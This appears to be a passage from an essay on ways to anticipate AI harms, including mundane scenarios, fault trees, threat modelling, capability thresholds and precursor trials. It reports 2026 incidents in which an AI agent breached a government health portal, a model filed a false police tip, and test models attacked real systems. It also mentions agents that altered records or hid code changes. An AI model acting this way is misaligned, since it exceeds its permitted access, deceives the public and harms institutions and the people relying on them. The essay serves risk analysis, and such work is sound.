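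Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. An asteroid posed a similar kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

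The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, rejects this distinction. It points out that forecasters also disagree about the risk of nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten, yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not count that risk as speculative. It also recalls that in early March 2020 some people knew Covid was spreading fast but thought a pandemic too speculative to worry about, because it depended on unproven assumptions. The group concludes that great uncertainty about a danger does not justify acting as if there were none.

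That conclusion is sound, but it does not show how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favouring measures that help whichever side is right, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and the AI Futures Project supports several of the same policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps accept that AI can do well on average and still, in the worst case, behave far worse than any human would. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. A mundane scenario can help a team apply that rule by showing where a product has gained such control without anyone deciding to give it.

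### What a scenario could have contained in 2026

Several AI agents caused trouble outside their developers' systems in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), the agent was carrying out a health research task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age.

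Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructs the delay from press reports and official accounts. The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI found it in mid-August. The company told the government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that was checked once a day. Staff read it the next day, and the agency took four more days to notify the country's cybersecurity authorities.

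In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the incident took about two months to come to light (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

A third set of incidents began with tests in which AI models had to attack a simulated computer system. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real systems, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, making this another case of one fault with many effects. Anthropic says that the models never strayed from the exercises and sometimes tried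 to stop. But when its researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

| Incident | What a mundane scenario could have contained | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | A routine research task and a late warning sent to a public inbox | The agent's ability to get past the portal's protections |
| Police tip | An agent that sends a false report through a public form | How often agents do this |
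| Cybersecurity tests | Two companies that misunderstand who has disconnected the test | A model that attacks despite signs that the target is real |

The police tip would suit a mundane scenario best, because it needs only an agent, a form and a clerk who has to read the result. A team could test for it by giving agents ordinary research tasks where they can reach a dummy form, then counting false submissions. The Medicare email is just as ordinary, but predicting the breach itself required someone who understood computer security. These judgements benefit from hindsight, and a team writing about household products would have had little reason to set a story in an AI company's test environment.

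The delays also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They imagine a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible, and they expect such behaviour to get the robot shut down and redesigned immediately. That can happen only once somebody notices, and OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach. Public records of such incidents may also be incomplete. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the Australian breach to illustrate the risk of underreporting and warns that European reporting duties have key limitations.

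### Methods that start from the disaster

Engineers build a fault tree in the opposite direction from a story, starting with the disaster and listing the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the disaster is that thousands of homes lose their heating and nobody can turn it back on. Using invented figures, say each update has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that testing misses, a 50 per cent chance of going to every home at once and, if faulty, a 10 per cent chance of also disabling the wall panels. The chance of disaster is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in 2,000 per update, which comes to about 0.6 per cent a year with 12 updates.

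Now suppose an engineer notices that the wall panels run on the same software as the assistant, so any fault that turns off the heating also disables them. The last figure rises from 10 to 100 per cent, and the yearly chance of disaster from 0.6 to nearly 6 per cent. The story of the woman who had forgotten how to use her wall panel shows why a working panel matters to one person, while the fault tree shows why the panel must not depend on the software it is meant to replace. A fault tree still needs realistic probabilities, and it leaves out any cause that nobody thought of.

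In threat modelling, a team assumes that someone wants the failure to happen, then lists who might attack the product, what they want and how they could get it. An attacker who wanted to turn off a city's heating would try to reach the system that sends out updates rather than one family's speaker. Anthropic uses case studies of agents that altered records or hid a code change to ground threat models that would otherwise be abstract. A mundane scenario can provide a similar starting point if someone then asks what an attacker would do with the same weakness.

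A capability threshold applies to a model, whatever product it ends up in. The developer decides beforehand which abilities would require stronger protections, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests for them without having to estimate how many people would misuse the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted stronger protections as a precaution before it had determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This is reasonable when a test is inconclusive and the possible harm is extreme. But thresholds bind only the companies that adopt them, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that openly available models are at most months behind the leading ones. They would put more effort into obstacles that an attacker would face later, such as screening of orders for synthetic biology materials.

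Researchers can also test a precursor, a step that a disaster would require but that they can observe safely. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This trial is better evidence than any story about a novice with a chatbot, because it measured what people managed to do. It does not show that the risk is zero. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 76 people, and by the 16/*d*² rule the trial would probably have missed an effect much smaller than 0.46 standard deviations. Models have also improved since mid-2025, so researchers need to repeat such trials with newer models.

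### Choosing a method

A team should choose its methods by describing the worst outcome it can think of, even if that outcome seems implausible.

| The worst outcome | Method |
|---|---|
| Harms one household, and someone can put it right | Mundane scenarios, followed by a test with a threshold |
| Harms many people at once through something they share | A fault tree |
| Happens because somebody wants it to | Threat modelling |
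| Is permanent, or too large for anyone to compensate | Capability thresholds and trials of precursors |
| Builds up over decades while every product works | Scenarios that revisit the same people, plus measures for the whole society |

If more than one row applies, the team needs each of those methods, and good results in one row do not make up for a failure in another. A product with an excellent record on small faults should still not go on sale if one update could leave a city without heating.

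Derek's assistant belongs in at least the first two rows. His story covers one returned box, but the same software runs in all 200,000 homes. An update that mistook every delivery for a return could cancel everyone's prescriptions on the same morning. The team may never know how likely that is, but it can send each update to 1,000 homes first and check their orders for a few days before updating the rest. A fault that shows up in those days will then affect 1,000 households instead of 200,000.
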